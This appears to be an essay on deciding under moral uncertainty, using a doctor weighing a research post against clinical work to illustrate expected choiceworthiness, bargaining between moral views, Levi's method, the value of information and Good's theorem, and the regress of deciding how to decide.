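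Ana can avoid this problem by asking which *option* is most likely to be best, however many views support it, but this method ignores how bad it would be to be wrong. She would again choose full-time research, which has a 51% chance of being best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the method's flaw with Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of two others, one will cure it completely and one will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the drug that brings relief, though it has no chance of being the best treatment. For the same reason, Ana should be reluctant to gamble on full-time research when the half-time post is nearly as good on the discovery view and far better on the care view.

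### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues recommend taking the stakes into account by averaging. Ana multiplies an option's score on each view by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results:

EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here P(T₁) is her confidence in the first view and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that view. The half-time post scores 0.51 × 9 + 0.49 × 9 = 9. Full-time research scores 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, and staying on the ward scores −0.2. So she should take the half-time post.

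The main argument for this rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts in much the same way, and it would be odd to need another method for values. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She also doesn't know whether she is missing a fact about what chickens can experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat.

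Lloyd points out a difference between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values. Someone who bets on a die hundreds of times can expect good and bad luck to even out, so maximising the average is very likely to work well in the long run. But if the care view is true, it is true every time Ana makes a choice, so a mistake about it won't even out. This removes one justification for averaging, though people also seem right to weigh the stakes in choices about facts that they will face only once. Jill, for example, can see which drug to prescribe even if she has only one patient.

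More seriously, the rule needs a common scale for all the views, and a view with enormous stakes can outweigh the rest.

### Letting the views bargain

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a rule that doesn't need a common scale. Ana imagines a negotiator for each view, whose bargaining power depends on her confidence in that view. She then does whatever the negotiators would agree on. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord have developed a parliamentary version, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote.

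Suppose Ana's negotiators will draw lots if they can't agree, with a 51% chance that the discovery negotiator chooses and a 49% chance that the care negotiator does. The draw is worth 0.2 to the discovery negotiator and −0.2 to the care negotiator, so both would much rather agree on the half-time post, which is worth 9 to each. Multiplying all the care view's scores by a thousand wouldn't change this, because each negotiator compares the options only on their own scale.

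But the result can depend on what would happen if the negotiators failed to agree. They might draw lots or do nothing, and since the negotiation is imaginary, there is no fact about which. Lloyd adds that a cautious negotiator gets less. In his example, a donor is 60% confident that she should fund global health and 40% confident that she should help future generations. If the health negotiator dislikes risk and the other doesn't mind it, they agree to spend only about half the money on health. It is hard to see why a view should get less money because it favours caution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness.

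### Dividing resources among the views

Lloyd proposes assigning each view a share of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in it. Imagined agents representing the views can then spend their shares or trade them. Under this proposal, the donor would give 60% of her money to global health and 40% to future generations.

Trade can leave every view better off. Suppose someone has some confidence in the view that the world most needs climate researchers, and some in the view that it most needs donations to global health. The agents might agree that she should spend more of her working hours on climate research and give more of her income to health than a plain division would require. Ana's agents could similarly agree that she should do research but give part of her salary to a dialysis clinic. The proposal's main strength is that each view gets the most influence where it has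 the most to gain, and nobody has to compare the views' scores.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness often gives very different advice about money. Suppose that, on each of the donor's views, a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to the cause that view favours. If she gives h% of her money to health, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8h, which she maximises by giving everything to health. Supporters of that rule could say that dividing the money is just a bad habit. Lloyd admits that people do something similar with their savings. When offered four bond funds and one share fund, many put four-fifths of their money in bonds simply because four of the five funds hold bonds. But he thinks the case for dividing the donation still looks convincing after reflection, unlike the case for dividing savings that way.

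Careers are harder to divide than money. Lloyd notes that two careers are less efficient than one, and half a research career might produce much less than half the results of a full one. If an option can't be divided, the agents hold a lottery in which each agent's chance of winning equals Ana's confidence in its view, though they can make a deal before the draw. Ana's agents would agree on the half-time post. If the group withdrew that offer and the agents had nothing else to trade, a draw with a 51% chance of research would decide her next ten years. That seems fair to the two views, but it is less clearly good for Ana.

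### Comparing strengths across views

Averaging only makes sense if a 10 on the discovery view means as much as a 10 on the care view. MacAskill and colleagues use an example about eating meat to show how much can depend on this assumption.

On a view called Ordinary Morality, one unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as one unit of animal welfare. Suppose that eating chicken gives someone 0.01 units of enjoyment and reduces the animal's welfare by 1 unit, while a vegetarian meal gives 0.001 units of enjoyment and harms no animal. Eating chicken scores 0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99, and eating the vegetarian meal scores 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

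Suppose the diner suspects that human and animal welfare matter equally. She could raise the value of animal welfare to that of human welfare, so that a unit of either is worth 10,000, or lower the value of human welfare to that of animal welfare, so that a unit of either is worth 1.

| Meal | Ordinary Morality | Equality, animals raised | Equality, humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
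| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

Both versions of equality rank the meals in the same order and by the same proportions, but they lead to very different choices when she averages each with Ordinary Morality. Let p be her confidence in equality.

If she raises animals, the chicken scores 99(1 − p) − 9,900p, which is 99 − 9,999p. The vegetarian meal always scores 10, so it scores higher than the chicken if p is more than 89/9,999, or about 0.9%.

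If she lowers the value of humans, the chicken scores 99 − 99.99p and the vegetarian meal scores 10 − 9.999p. The vegetarian meal then scores higher only if p is above 89/89.991, or about 98.9%. Someone who is 50% confident that animals matter equally should therefore eat the chicken on this scaling but avoid it on the other.

Sceptics conclude that no scaling is right. Ana can learn from a view that the gap between two options is twice the gap between two others, but multiplying all the view's scores by ten would preserve that ratio, so the size of the numbers seems arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy. For example, if two views differ only on whether animals count, it is natural to assume that saving a human life matters equally on both. They treat the raised and lowered versions of equality as different moral views, and think people should use ordinary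 moral arguments to decide how much confidence to give each.

The reason for a change of mind can help show how much is at stake. Suppose Ana used to think her own patients mattered more than people who will get the disease in future, and now suspects that they all matter equally. If she came to doubt her old view because only chance brought her patients to her ward, she should probably give future patients as much weight as she used to give her own. If she instead came to doubt that a doctor's relationship with a patient adds any value, she should give her own patients only as much weight as she used to give future patients, and much less is at stake.

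A mixed view can also help someone compare two simpler ones. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who isn't sure whether pleasure, achievement or both are valuable, but knows how he would trade them off if both were. They think he can reasonably use the same trade-off to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does. Ana could ask herself how many years on the ward she would give up for a modest discovery if both mattered. If she has no idea, or thinks the two can't be compared, this method won't help her.

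For views that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling their scores to have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out numbers are, so that each view has roughly equal influence. If we apply this to the two meals and the option of eating nothing, which scores 0 on every view, the vegetarian meal wins once confidence in equality passes about 49%, whichever version of equality we start from. They wouldn't use this method where views can be compared, because it rules out the possibility that more is at stake on one view than on another.

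### Views with enormous stakes

Suppose the diner is 80% confident in Ordinary Morality, 19% confident in equality with humans lowered, and 1% confident in equality with animals raised. The chicken's expected score is about −20 and the vegetarian meal's is about 8, a ranking determined by the view she finds least likely.

In a starker example from Zanetti, someone is 99% confident that option C is worth 100 and option A is worth nothing. She gives the remaining 1% to the view that A is worth 9,999 and C is worth nothing. Weighted by her confidence, A scores 99.99 and C scores 99, so by this measure she should choose A even though she is 99% sure it is worthless.

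If a view has infinite stakes, the calculation can break down. MacAskill and colleagues consider an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Anyone with even slight confidence in that view would seem to be forbidden from lying to save ten lives. But a person should probably also give some tiny credence to a view on which it is infinitely wrong *not* to save them. Both options then have a chance of being infinitely bad, and the rule can't rank them. MacAskill and colleagues don't think it's reasonable to give such views zero credence. They point out that the problem isn't special to values, since uncertainty about facts also causes it, for instance if someone thinks there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. This doesn't solve the problem.

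Zanetti makes a more practical suggestion. He compares choosing a scale to a scientist's choice of a model, and suggests that someone wary of relying on a single model should look for an option that does well enough on several. Ana can test several scales by multiplying all the care view's scores by a different number each time. The half-time post keeps the highest expected score unless she makes those scores more than about 18 times smaller or nearly 20 times larger, so it is a fairly safe choice even if she doesn't know the exact exchange rate.

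### Using the person's own desires

Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks all these problems come from using the views' scores. He proposes that Ana ask how much she would want an option if a view were true, and average those answers instead:

ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A | T₁) + P(T₂) × d(A | T₂) + …

Here d(A | T₁) is how much she would want option A supposing the first view is true, taking into account everything else she cares about.

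His example is a lottery winner who could give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. She is 40% confident in a view on which the charity scores 1,000 and her family 10, and 60% confident in a view on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. Averaging the scores gives 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. But suppose that even if she were sure the first view was true, she would want to give to the charity only somewhat more than to her family, say 50 against 30. If her desires under the second view match its scores, averaging her desires gives 44 for the charity and 48 for her family.

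This has three advantages. The numbers all measure her desires, so they share one scale. She can also consider views that don't score options, such as the Ten Commandments. And a view with enormous stakes can outweigh the others only if she would care enormously about those stakes.

The last advantage is also a weakness, because someone can escape a demanding view by deciding that she wouldn't care much even if it were true. Makins accepts this because he is describing how to pursue one's ends effectively, and he thinks we can still criticise such a person morally. But Ana isn't sure that her ends are the right ones, and his rule takes as given how much she would care about each of them. A subjectivist will find this less worrying than a realist will. Ana would also have to predict what she would want if she were convinced of a view, and people aren't especially good at predicting such things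 about themselves.

### Uncertainty about the rules

Ana now has several rules but isn't certain which is correct. She could look for a rule for choosing between them, but she might be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end.

MacAskill and colleagues don't think anyone is really uncertain at every level at once. Being able to doubt any one level doesn't mean a person could doubt them all together, and most people lose track after three or four. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that every theory of choice must at some point apply to people who don't believe it. Someone might reject even the rule "deal with uncertainty however you see fit."

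The economist Philip Trammell gives a more mathematical answer, showing that under certain conditions the verdicts at higher and higher levels converge. Roughly, if rules disagree about how good an option is, each rule for combining them may give a score in between. The range of scores can then keep shrinking to a single score, even if the person never becomes certain of any rule. The result holds only if the rules' scores are comparable, so someone who doubts that they are can't rely on it.

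Ana can check whether the rules disagree about her choice more easily than she can work out which rule is correct. Averaging, bargaining and Lloyd's division all recommend the half-time post. The two rules that recommend full-time research do so only because they ignore the stakes. She can therefore take the half-time post without knowing which of the first three rules is correct.

### Should value uncertainty guide action at all?

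Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the whole project because they think what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how confident people are in each. On their view, being unsure doesn't change what Ana ought to do.

Weatherson objects that someone who hedges between moral views cares about the wrong thing. A good person cares about her patients, for example, and doesn't need a separate desire to do whatever turns out to be right. In another example, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it. He thinks it's possible, but unlikely, that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home.

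Harman objects to treating moral ignorance as an excuse. She thinks that someone who believes a wrong act is morally required doesn't care enough about the features that make it wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob's example is misleading because he would presumably enjoy doing something else with the time. If he had two equally quick routes home and one passed some beautiful buildings, it would make sense to take that one just in case. They also point out that a person can hedge between kindness and honesty while caring directly about both. They reply to Harman that someone who has done her best to find out what is right, and still can't tell, isn't like someone who never tried.

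The two sides may partly be judging different things. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend escape from slavery although he is convinced that this is wrong. His action is admirable, and we would miss this if we judged it only by his beliefs. But Ana can't follow the advice to act on the true view, just as Jill can't follow the advice to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. Harman and Weatherson may be right about what would be best for Ana to do, but she still needs a method of choosing that she can follow by Friday, and a sensible method has to depend on what she believes.

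### When there is no time to settle the weights

All the rules so far require Ana to say how confident she is in each view, but she may have no good reason to say 51% rather than 40% or 70%. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) summarises a method from the philosopher Isaac Levi that doesn't require her to put a number on her confidence. Levi meant it for people who can't reconcile their values before they have to act, either because they have run out of time or because no single trade-off is correct.

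Levi would have Ana identify the values that bear on the choice and consider every way of weighting them that she can't rule out. She keeps any option that is best under at least one of those weightings and drops the rest. Then she uses secondary values, which she had set aside, to choose among the remaining options. If the secondary values also conflict, she can repeat the process.

In Ana's table, full-time research is best only if she gives the discovery view at least 95% of the weight, and staying on the ward is best only if she gives it 5% or less. The half-time post is best everywhere in between, so it is her best option if she is sure that neither view deserves more than 90% of the weight.

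Levi's test also rules out bad compromises. Suppose the half-time post would leave Ana too busy to do either job properly, and scores −1 on both views. Then it isn't best on any weighting, because at least one of the full-time options always scores 0 or more. Ana should drop it, even if it seems fair to both sides.

That would leave the two full-time options, and both pass if she can't rule out an even split between her values. Averaging would favour research by 0.4 points, but only because she happened to write down 51%. Under Levi's method, her main values don't settle the choice, so she could then consider her salary, how close she would live to her sister, or how easily she could change her mind. She would turn to these only after her more important values had failed to settle the choice, so letting them decide how she spends ten years is more reasonable than it may seem.

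London and Mohseni add that reflection can change the conflict itself as well as adjust the weights. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Ana's values may sometimes conflict in this way. If what she would miss about the ward is following a few patients for years, a weekly clinic might preserve most of that.

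### Keeping options open

If someone doesn't know which of her goals is right, being able to change her mind is an especially useful secondary value. It is most useful when one choice is much harder to undo than the other, and when she is likely to learn something later that could change her decision.

Suppose the half-time post has fallen through, but the hospital will hold Ana's job for two years if she takes a short research contract. The project is less ambitious, so if research is right for her, this choice is worth 9 points instead of 10. If research is wrong for her, she can return to the hospital, and she loses 2 points instead of 10.

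Keeping the job open lowers her score by 1 point if research is right for her and raises it by 8 if it isn't. That makes it worth doing if the chance that research is wrong for her is more than one in nine, or about 11%. If that chance is 49%, the short contract has an expected score of about 3.6, compared with 0.2 for the ten-year post. This assumes that two years would be long enough to find out and that she would go back if research turned out to be wrong for her. By then she might care so much about research that she no longer wanted to return, whether or not research had been the better choice.

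Keeping options open also has less obvious drawbacks. A supervisor may give the best problems to people who will stay to finish them. Ana may put less into research if she spends her evenings keeping up her clinical skills. Some of the most worthwhile goals take ten years of steady work, so a person who always keeps other options open may never reach any of them. If she keeps an option open at 30, 32 and 34, she faces these drawbacks each time.

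She should also check which choice keeps more options open. If the hospital would take her back in two years but the research group would never repeat its offer, staying on the ward is the decision she couldn't undo, even though it feels cautious because nothing changes.

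## How much time is the question worth?

Keeping her old job open helps Ana only if she learns something in the meantime that could change her mind. Any other check on her goal also helps only if it could change her mind, and every check takes time. Decision theorists judge whether a check is worth the time by its value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding with the information than without it.

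### Ana's trial in numbers

Go back to the week when the research group offered Ana a trial. Suppose she was 70% confident that helping to discover something was a good goal for her. The post is worth 100 if the goal is good and 20 if it isn't, and staying at the hospital is worth 60 either way. (These numbers assume a common scale for the two careers, which may not exist.)

If she decides at once, the post has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. That is more than 60, so she should accept it.

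Suppose she could find out for certain whether the goal is good. If it is, she takes the post and gets 100. If it isn't, she stays at the hospital and gets 60. Before she finds out, she can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, which is 12 points more than if she accepted without finding out. The whole gain comes from the 30% chance of learning that the goal isn't good, in which case she avoids a post worth 40 points less than the hospital. Learning that the goal is good gains her nothing, because she was going to accept anyway.

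Certainty is worth 12 points to her, and nothing she could read, try or ask can be worth more, so she should give up at most 12 points for any check. If the goal is good, the post beats the hospital by 40 points over ten years, or 4 points a year, so certainty is worth about three years of that advantage.

A real trial would sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose hers is right 80% of the time, whether the goal is good or bad. There is a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance that the goal is bad and she drops it because of the trial, which gains her 40 points. There is also a 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% chance that the goal is good and she drops it because of the trial, which loses her 40 points. The trial therefore raises her expected value by (0.24 − 0.14) × 40 = 4 points, from 76 to 80, which is about a year's advantage in return for two weeks of leave.

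A trial that was right only 60% of the time would be worthless, because she would accept the post whatever the result. A discouraging result would lower her confidence from 70% to about 61%, and the post is the better choice whenever she is more than 50% confident.

| How often the trial is right | Expected value of deciding after it | What the trial is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76 | 0 |
| 70% | 76 | 0 |
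| 80% | 80 | 4 |
| 90% | 84 | 8 |
| 100% | 88 | 12 |

Her starting confidence also matters. Certainty would be worth 20 points if she were 50% confident in the goal, but only 2 points if she were 95% confident. So even a very important question may not deserve much more of her time if she is already fairly sure of the answer.

### Good's theorem

In Ana's table, the trial's value is sometimes zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. If evidence is free, someone who maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking at it before she chooses.

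Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse could work out its chances from just the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. Both probabilities may be correct relative to the evidence behind them, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good replied that the bettor can expect to make better bets by using the extra evidence.

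His proof is short. For each option j and each possible result k, let f(j,k) be the expected value of choosing j after seeing k, multiplied by the probability of k. For Ana's 80% trial, the figures are:

| | Encouraging result | Discouraging result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 57.2 | 18.8 | 76 |
| Hospital | 37.2 | 22.8 | 60 |
| Best option after each result | 57.2 | 22.8 | 80 |

If Ana skips the trial, she has to choose one row and keep it whatever the result would have been, so the best she can do is 76. If she sees the result first, she can choose the larger number in each column, and gets 80. In general:

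Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because a person who has seen the evidence can still choose the option she would have chosen without it. The two sides are equal when the same option is best after every result, as with the 60% trial.

Several people had found versions of this argument before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a two-page note that he never published. Brian Skyrms found the note in the Ramsey archives in Cambridge in 1986. Torsell points out that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two closely related arguments in 1931, which later writers neglected.

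### When free evidence can hurt

Good's theorem is about expected outcomes, so a person may still be unlucky. Ana has a 14% chance of being discouraged from taking a post that would have been good for her. The proof also relies on assumptions that can fail. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion clearly false as a general claim.

One assumption is that looking at the evidence doesn't affect how well the options turn out. If the head of the group takes Ana's request for a trial as a sign that she isn't committed, and gives the best project to someone else, then asking for the trial has made the post worse. London and Mohseni cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that gathering information can leave people worse off because of how others respond.

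The theorem also assumes that Ana has exact probabilities and values. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't extend to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, given the plausible rules for how such people should decide. This exception may well apply to Ana, who might be unable to say whether she is 70% or only 55% confident in her goal, or how many points a discovery is worth.

Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, finds a further exception for information about how to make decisions. Someone might learn that a pessimistic theory of risk is correct, and therefore that all her options are worse than she thought, but learn nothing about which is best.

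These exceptions matter less to Ana than the requirement that getting the evidence take no time or effort, because for her it always does. The theorem gives her a reason to consider evidence she already has, such as a former colleague's email about why he left research, but it doesn't help her decide how many more former colleagues to ring.

### What is moral information worth?

The sums so far don't depend on whether Ana is unsure about facts or about values. But as far as MacAskill and colleagues know, they were the first to use this method for values rather than only for facts. They use the term "moral information" for anything, including arguments and experiences, that should change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim.

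In one of their examples, the head of a foundation can give $10 million to a malaria charity or to campaigns against keeping hens in cages. The charity would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, at $100 per year. The campaigns would spare 380 million hens one year each in a cage. She is 99% confident that this has no value and 1% confident that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

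If that view is right, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years. At a 1% chance, their expected value is 38,000 years, so she should fund the malaria charity. But if she learned for certain that the view was right, she would switch and do 3.7 million years' more good. A 1% chance of that is worth 37,000 years, which the malaria charity would need $3.7 million to achieve. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for certainty on top of the $10 million, or 27% of the $13.7 million total. If her budget is fixed, she should still be willing to spend up to 27% of it on finding out.

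Their other example is Sophie, a student who could become a lawyer or work for a charity abroad. As a lawyer, she could make life 30% better for 22 members of her family. At the charity, she could save a hundred strangers' lives. She is 95% confident that helping her family is a hundred times more important than helping strangers, and 5% confident that strangers matter just as much.

MacAskill and colleagues give Sophie's law career an expected value of 660 units and the charity 595, so she should become a lawyer. If she discovered that strangers matter equally, she would switch and gain 9,340 units, and a 5% chance of that is worth 467. A year of legal work produces 16.5 units, so 467 units equals about 28 years of it. If she has forty years in total to divide between study and work, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of them studying to know the answer for certain.

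They conclude that sixteen years is the most time Sophie should spend studying ethics, not that she should study for that long. She might learn nearly everything she could in a few years. Postponing her career could also mean losing the years at the end of it, when she would probably have the most influence, and might rule out some jobs.

The figure also depends heavily on the scale. MacAskill and colleagues keep the value of helping her family fixed, so if she discovers that strangers matter equally, they matter a hundred times more than she thought. If she kept the value of saving a stranger fixed and discovered that her family mattered less, the same method would make certainty worth less than four months.

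### Why unreliable answers are worth less

Neither Sophie nor the head of the foundation could become certain of a controversial moral view. Suppose the head of the foundation can read what philosophers have written about animals, and thinks the majority view among them is right about moral questions 90% of the time. She is 99% confident that cages don't matter. If most of the philosophers disagree with her, they are probably wrong, because she thinks there is a 0.9% chance that they favour the hens and are right, and a 9.9% chance that they favour the hens and are wrong.

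So if they favour the hens, her confidence should rise only from 1% to about 8%. That is enough to make her switch, because so much is at stake if the hens matter, but the switch would be a mistake more than nine times out of ten. Allowing for these mistakes, MacAskill and colleagues value the information at about $2.3 million instead of $3.7 million.

If she thinks the philosophers are right 75% of the time, their writing is worth only about $300,000 to her. At 70%, it is worth nothing for this decision, because she would fund the malaria charity whatever they concluded.

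The answer depends on a number that is very hard to find. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record, but philosophers can't be scored that way because there is no agreed list of right answers. Ana's 80% is hard to check for the same reason. Two weeks in a laboratory may show fairly reliably whether the work absorbs her, but they are probably a much less reliable guide to whether a discovery matters more than the patients she would leave.

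MacAskill and colleagues suggest using a person's own record as a rough guide. She can ask how many months she has spent thinking about ethics, how often this changed her mind, and how much better her choices became as a result. Tarsney objected that changes of mind may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably overreact to new moral ideas quite often, but they think self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

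This kind of record can make reflection look more useful than it is for a particular decision. Ana has changed her mind about her goal several times this month, and each change felt important. To judge whether another week of thinking would help her answer the group, she should count only the changes that would have reversed her answer.

### Making a goal more precise

So far Ana's options have stayed the same while she learned more about them. London and Mohseni prove a related theorem about "value refinement," in which a person looks more closely at what her options involve and what she values about them.

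For example, "taking the post" could mean growing kidney cells in a dish or tracing the disease through hospital records. Ana hasn't distinguished between these, so her 76 covers both. If she accepts without thinking further, she could end up doing either.

London and Mohseni assume that her expectations obey a reflection principle:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Here U₀(A) is the value she gives option A now, and u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give its two versions after reflection. If she simply chose A, she would get the first version with probability q. E is the average over all the ways her reflection might turn out.

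So her current estimate of the post's value should equal the estimate she expects to have after thinking about it more carefully. If she expects more thought to lower her estimate, she should lower it now.

They also assume that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. They can then prove that she should expect to gain by refining the option she currently likes best:

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀(A)

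This is because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than an average of them. Suppose Ana would be equally likely to end up with either kind of work, and on reflection she values the records at 90 and the cells at 62. The average is still 76, but now she can ask to work on the records and get 90. If she had valued them equally, she would have lost nothing.

Good's theorem guarantees only that evidence won't make things worse on average, because the evidence might not affect the choice. London and Mohseni can guarantee a gain because refinement splits the option the agent was about to take, and she can use any difference between the parts.

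This supports Richardson's advice to make a vague goal specific before pursuing it. London and Mohseni describe rational choice as a two-stage process in which people refine their values and then maximise. They show that refinement has some chance of resolving a conflict between values by revealing a version of an option that does better on all of them. The chance is above zero whenever a person can't rule out finding such a version, but it could be tiny.

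### What refinement leaves out

The gain depends on Ana being able to choose the better version. If the group assigns projects after people arrive, she may discover that she would love the records and hate the cells but have no way to pick. She would then be left with the average, which she might decide was no longer worth accepting.

The main theorem also leaves out what a person gives up in order to reflect. London and Mohseni include this in a separate result, in which she gives up the same amount for each refinement and gains less from each than from the one before. She should then continue as long as the next refinement is likely to gain her more than she gives up for it. For example, if Ana's refinements would gain 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points and she gives up 2 points for each, she should stop after three, with a net gain of 11.5. This is sensible advice, but she would need to know roughly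 how much a distinction will help before she has thought of it.

A more basic limit is that refinement starts from commitments a person already endorses and makes them more specific. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what people care about. They measure the gain from refinement by the person's own values, so even a man who lives for revenge can expect to gain by refining his plans. He may realise that he wants to humiliate his enemy rather than injure him, and choose his methods accordingly. But the theorem gives him no reason to ask whether revenge is worth pursuing.

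Likewise, if Ana works out which kind of discovery she wants, she can expect to do better by her own standards. But she will have learned nothing about whether discovery is worth ten years, unless seeing the goal more clearly makes her doubt it.

### Deciding how long to decide

To use any of these methods, Ana has to compare what she would gain from further thought with what she would lose by it. But estimating the gain also takes thought, as does deciding how carefully to estimate it. She seems to need an answer to each new question before she can answer the previous one. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people do stop somewhere in daily life. It is hard to explain why stopping there is rational.

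In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that standard decision theory seems to require someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π to calculate it, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

#### Simon and satisficing

One way to save effort is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955. A person decides in advance what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies.

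*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) uses the example of booking a hotel for a conference. A traveller wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast. She books the first one she finds that meets all four conditions. This saves her a lot of searching, but she may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and then book a barely acceptable one for $149.

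The philosopher Jon Elster thought satisficing could also end the regress. At some point, a person decides that she has deliberated well enough and acts. Thorstad replies that satisficing involves choices of its own. The traveller has to decide how many stars to insist on, where to look first and whether to lower her standards if nothing meets them. She could deliberate about each of these, so the regress can start again.

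This seems right as an objection to Elster's argument, though it doesn't show that satisficing is a bad habit. Ana could satisfice by doing the first check that takes less than a weekend and might change her answer, instead of searching for the best one. She would still have chosen the weekend limit somewhat arbitrarily.

#### Lipman's complete list

Lipman (1991) takes a mathematical approach in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. His example is someone who can take either $100 or a sum that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so in one sense she has all the information she needs. But she hasn't worked out whether it is prime, so she has to treat the sum as uncertain.

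She therefore has more than two options, because she could also try to test the number. If she doesn't know how hard the test is, she could also buy a book about such tests. Lipman starts with the list of simple actions and adds every way of thinking about them, then every way of choosing among those ways of thinking, and so on. He proves that this process eventually reaches a list with nothing left to add, though it may take more than any finite or ordinary infinite number of steps.

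The person takes whichever option on that list seems best to her. She can't complain that she should have thought more, because thinking more is already one of the options.

The infinite sequence is a way for economists to build a consistent model of the person. Lipman is explicit that she doesn't go through it herself. His result answers the objection that someone with limited powers of reasoning can't sensibly be described as choosing the best way to reason. Ana couldn't write out such a list, and even if she could, she would still have to work out which item was best.

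#### Judging each level separately

Thorstad proposes judging each level of the regress by itself. What Ana should do, how she should think about it and how closely she should monitor her thinking are separate questions, and she can get one right and another wrong. He thinks the regress looks worse than it is because people assume that a choice is rational only if every level above it is rational too.

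He illustrates this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They have reasoned badly, but their policy of accepting quick answers unchecked may have been a good one, because checking every easy sum would waste a lot of time. Similarly, Ana might spend a sensible amount of time on her decision and still choose the wrong career, which wouldn't show that she should have spent longer.

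On this view, people face only the levels they can do something about, usually just the first few. Thorstad says the best response to some higher-level questions may be to do nothing, because thinking about them would take too much time and effort and be too unreliable.

Research on metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, suggests how people manage the levels they do face. *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality* (Doyle 1989) describes a common view in artificial intelligence that controlling one's reasoning means allocating limited computing resources well. People seem to do this mainly without calculation. Thorstad reports that when a problem has a tempting wrong answer, people take longer, feel less confident and have a stronger sense that something is off. On an increasingly popular view, people rely heavily on such feelings to judge when to think again.

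That would help explain how people avoid the regress, since having a feeling doesn't require a further decision. But the evidence comes largely from short puzzles. Ana's unease might mean she has overlooked something, or only that the choice is frightening, and she has had very little practice telling the two apart in decisions this big.

### Ending the regress in practice

Harris points out that a person is always either deciding or still deliberating. She can't wait neutrally until she finds the right method, because waiting is a way of deliberating. He sums up his solution as "when forced, do your best". If Ana spends her last three days comparing ways to decide, she has chosen to spend them that way, even if she didn't mean to.

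Mistakes also usually matter less at higher levels. Ana could lose years by taking the wrong post, but she loses only an evening if she spends four evenings on the question when she should have spent three. Deciding too soon could do more harm, but only if the missing evening would have changed her answer. So she can reasonably make a rough guess at how long to think, without worrying much about how she arrived at it.

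She can make that guess in a few minutes, starting by asking what she might hear that would make her refuse the post. If she can't think of anything, further checks are worthless for this decision.

If she can think of something, she should work out what certainty would be worth before she estimates how reliable the check is. With the figures from before her trial, certainty was worth 12 points, or about three years' advantage. Taking a two-year ethics degree first would lose her about two years' advantage, or 8 points. By the table above, the degree would have to give her the right answer more than 90% of the time to be worth that. That is too much to expect, so she can rule the degree out. Two weeks of leave would lose her so little that it is worth a closer look.

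Then she can work out how strong the evidence would have to be to change her answer. If she is 70% confident that the goal is good, a result must be more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely when the goal is bad as when it is good. Before the trial, she guessed that she would be three times as likely to stop caring about the results on good days if the goal was bad, but only 1.4 times as likely to feel ordinary boredom. Boredom alone therefore shouldn't make her refuse.

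## When should one stop reflecting and commit?

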